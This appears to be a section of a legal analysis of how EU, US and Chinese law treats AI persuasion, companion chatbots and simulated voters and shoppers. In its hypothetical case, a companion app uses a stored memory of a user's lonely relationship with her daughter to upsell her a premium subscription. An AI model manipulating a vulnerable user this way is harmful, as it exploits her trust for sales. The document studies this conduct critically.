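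Article 19 requires advertisers to tell people which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad. They must also keep records of their methods. None of the other laws comes closer to requiring disclosure of a simulation, but Article 19 covers targeting and delivery, not how the message was written or selected.

The AI Act will add duties, such as managing risks and arranging human oversight, for "high-risk" systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. The European Union has postponed these duties to December 2027. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists as high-risk ad-targeting systems and chatbots that promote a candidate. A system that only drafts slogans for a party isn't high-risk, and neither is one that academics use to model voters for research.

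### US states and the First Amendment

The United States has no general federal law on manipulation by AI, but several states have started by regulating companion chatbots. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is an AI and measures to detect suicidal thoughts, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Violations can bring penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's law has similar aims but adds protections for minors and lets people who have been harmed sue.

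The Oregon and Washington laws go further. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) says they extend to engagement optimisation and design, so they concern how an app keeps people talking as well as what it discloses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes the West Coast laws together as a framework for chatbots' interactions with minors, so they may protect an adult like Ruth less.

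Other American rules cover particular ways of reaching people:

- Bots: since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The ban requires intent to deceive, and a clear disclosure is a defence.
- Digital replicas: Tennessee and several other states restrict unauthorised copies of a person's voice or appearance. A private text simulation copies neither.
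- Election messages: more than half of the states restrict deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates. They don't generally restrict tailored text.
- Calls: the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under federal law, so automated calls to mobile phones generally need the recipient's consent.
- Texts: the same law requires consent for texts sent with an autodialler, which the Supreme Court in 2021 limited to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns that text people from a voter list can usually avoid the requirement, even if a bot answers the replies.

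Stricter laws would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. The Supreme Court has struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets and has held that lies do not lose protection merely because they are false. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Governments can still punish fraud, and courts accept requirements to disclose facts, such as who paid for an ad, more readily than bans on speech.

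A 2011 Supreme Court case about prescription records comes closest to tailored persuasion. Drug companies were buying records of what individual doctors prescribed, which their sales representatives used to tailor their pitches. Vermont banned the use of the records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The court struck down the ban because it singled out marketers but let others use the same information for other purposes. It suggested that a broader privacy law might have survived. By the same reasoning, a law that banned simulating people only for persuasion would be vulnerable, and one that restricted what anyone may do with personal data would be safer.

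California's general privacy law already counts inferences about someone's preferences and attitudes as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. But it applies to businesses above a certain size, so it usually doesn't cover a political campaign.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates the relationship between a user and an agent more directly. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services in April 2026. The measures limit how models behave and hold providers liable for violations, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a provider must assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches one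 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The December 2025 draft would have prohibited providers from setting "emotional traps" that lead users to make unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to be addictive or to replace social contact. It would also have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft covered services offered to the public that interact emotionally with people, so it would not have applied to a company that privately questions simulated customers.

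### A companion app sells upgrades

Suppose Ruth's companion app has recorded that her daughter rarely phones. One evening it tells her that she would feel less alone with the premium version, and she buys it for €10 a month.

The AI Act's ban would be hard to apply. Using Ruth's loneliness to sell to her may be a manipulative technique, but €10 a month is probably not significant harm. The case would be stronger if she became dependent on the app or gradually spent her savings on it, since harm can build up over time. If the app exploited an age-related decline in her mental abilities, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, but it also requires significant harm.

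An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, fits better. It prohibits traders from exploiting a misfortune they know about, if it is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An authority would have to show that the exploitation made Ruth likely to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, but not that she suffered significant harm. Knowledge is often difficult to prove, but here the memory stream contains a dated entry about her daughter. The company could reply that no employee read it, and a court would have to decide whether the software's records count as the company's knowledge.

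Under the GDPR, the company also needs a valid ground for using Ruth's private conversations in marketing, and it must stop if she objects. New York's companion law would require the app to tell Ruth that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows. The US Federal Trade Commission could act if the sales pitch was unfair or deceptive, for instance if the app falsely told her that her companion would disappear. China's draft ban on "emotional traps" would fit this case closely if the final measures kept it.

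None of these laws stops the app from making an honest offer when Ruth is likely to accept. If she often runs out of messages, it can tell her that the premium version allows more.

### A campaign simulates named voters

In the second case, a party buys shopping and social media data on 50,000 named voters. It simulates each voter and shows them the online ad that got the best response from their simulation.

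In the EU, the party's ad targeting breaks Regulation 2024/900 because the party didn't collect the data from the voters and didn't get their separate consent. If it also used the simulations to infer their political beliefs, it also breaks the ban on profiling with sensitive data. The authority must prove that the party used personal data to decide who saw which ad, and the records that the party has to keep would help with this. The authority doesn't have to prove that the ads were false or changed anyone's vote.

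The party could instead use the 50,000 simulations to find one ad and show it to everybody. Article 18 would probably not apply, because the party isn't targeting anyone. The GDPR still would, because the party used data about real people to predict their political opinions. The party would need explicit consent or another exception, and national law may give parties some leeway during elections. The GDPR would apply in the same way if the party used the simulations to prepare canvassers for doorstep conversations, but Article 18 wouldn't, since it covers only online ads.

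In the United States, most of this would be legal. Campaigns can obtain voter files and buy commercial data, and the state privacy laws that restrict businesses usually exempt campaigns. If a bot then talked to the voters, some states would require it to identify itself. The election deepfake laws wouldn't apply unless the ads contained a realistic fake.

### A retailer tests slogans on a simulated population

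Suppose a shoe retailer invents 1,000 shoppers from census statistics, tests 100 slogans on them and prints the winner on posters. The GDPR doesn't apply, because none of the shoppers is a real person. If the retailer simulated its actual customers instead, it would need a legal basis for using their data, even though everyone would see the same poster.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation fits this case poorly. The simulated shoppers' answers never reach a customer, and it is debatable whether an AI system "deploys" a technique if it only helped a retailer choose the words on a poster. Buying the wrong shoes also isn't significant harm. If the slogan is false, ordinary consumer law is enough. In both the EU and the United States, an authority would have to show that the slogan was likely to mislead a typical consumer about something that matters to the purchase, regardless of how the retailer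 found the slogan.

A true slogan that works by making people ashamed of their old shoes is probably legal, whether it came from a simulation or an advertising agency, because consumer law applies only to the slogan and not to how it was devised. The simulation makes such slogans cheaper to find.

### Reaching the simulation itself

The AI Act's high-risk category for elections deliberately excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to. This appears to exempt simulated voters whose answers only campaign staff read. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on this point, arguing that software for predicting voters' behaviour should count as high-risk when its results feed directly into microtargeting or campaign strategy. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

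That proposal makes sense for targeting, where the prediction determines what a particular voter sees. Extending it to all campaign strategy would be harder to justify, because it could cover an ordinary statistical model that a small party uses to choose which issues to talk about. An American version would also face the First Amendment objection that a campaign's private preparation is part of its speech.

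Data protection law avoids much of this problem because it regulates the use of people's data, whatever the purpose. But it is hard to enforce, because a company that ignores the consent rules is unlikely to send people the required notice. Data protection authorities can demand files and inspect premises, but they first need a reason to investigate, and they can rarely find one in the finished message.
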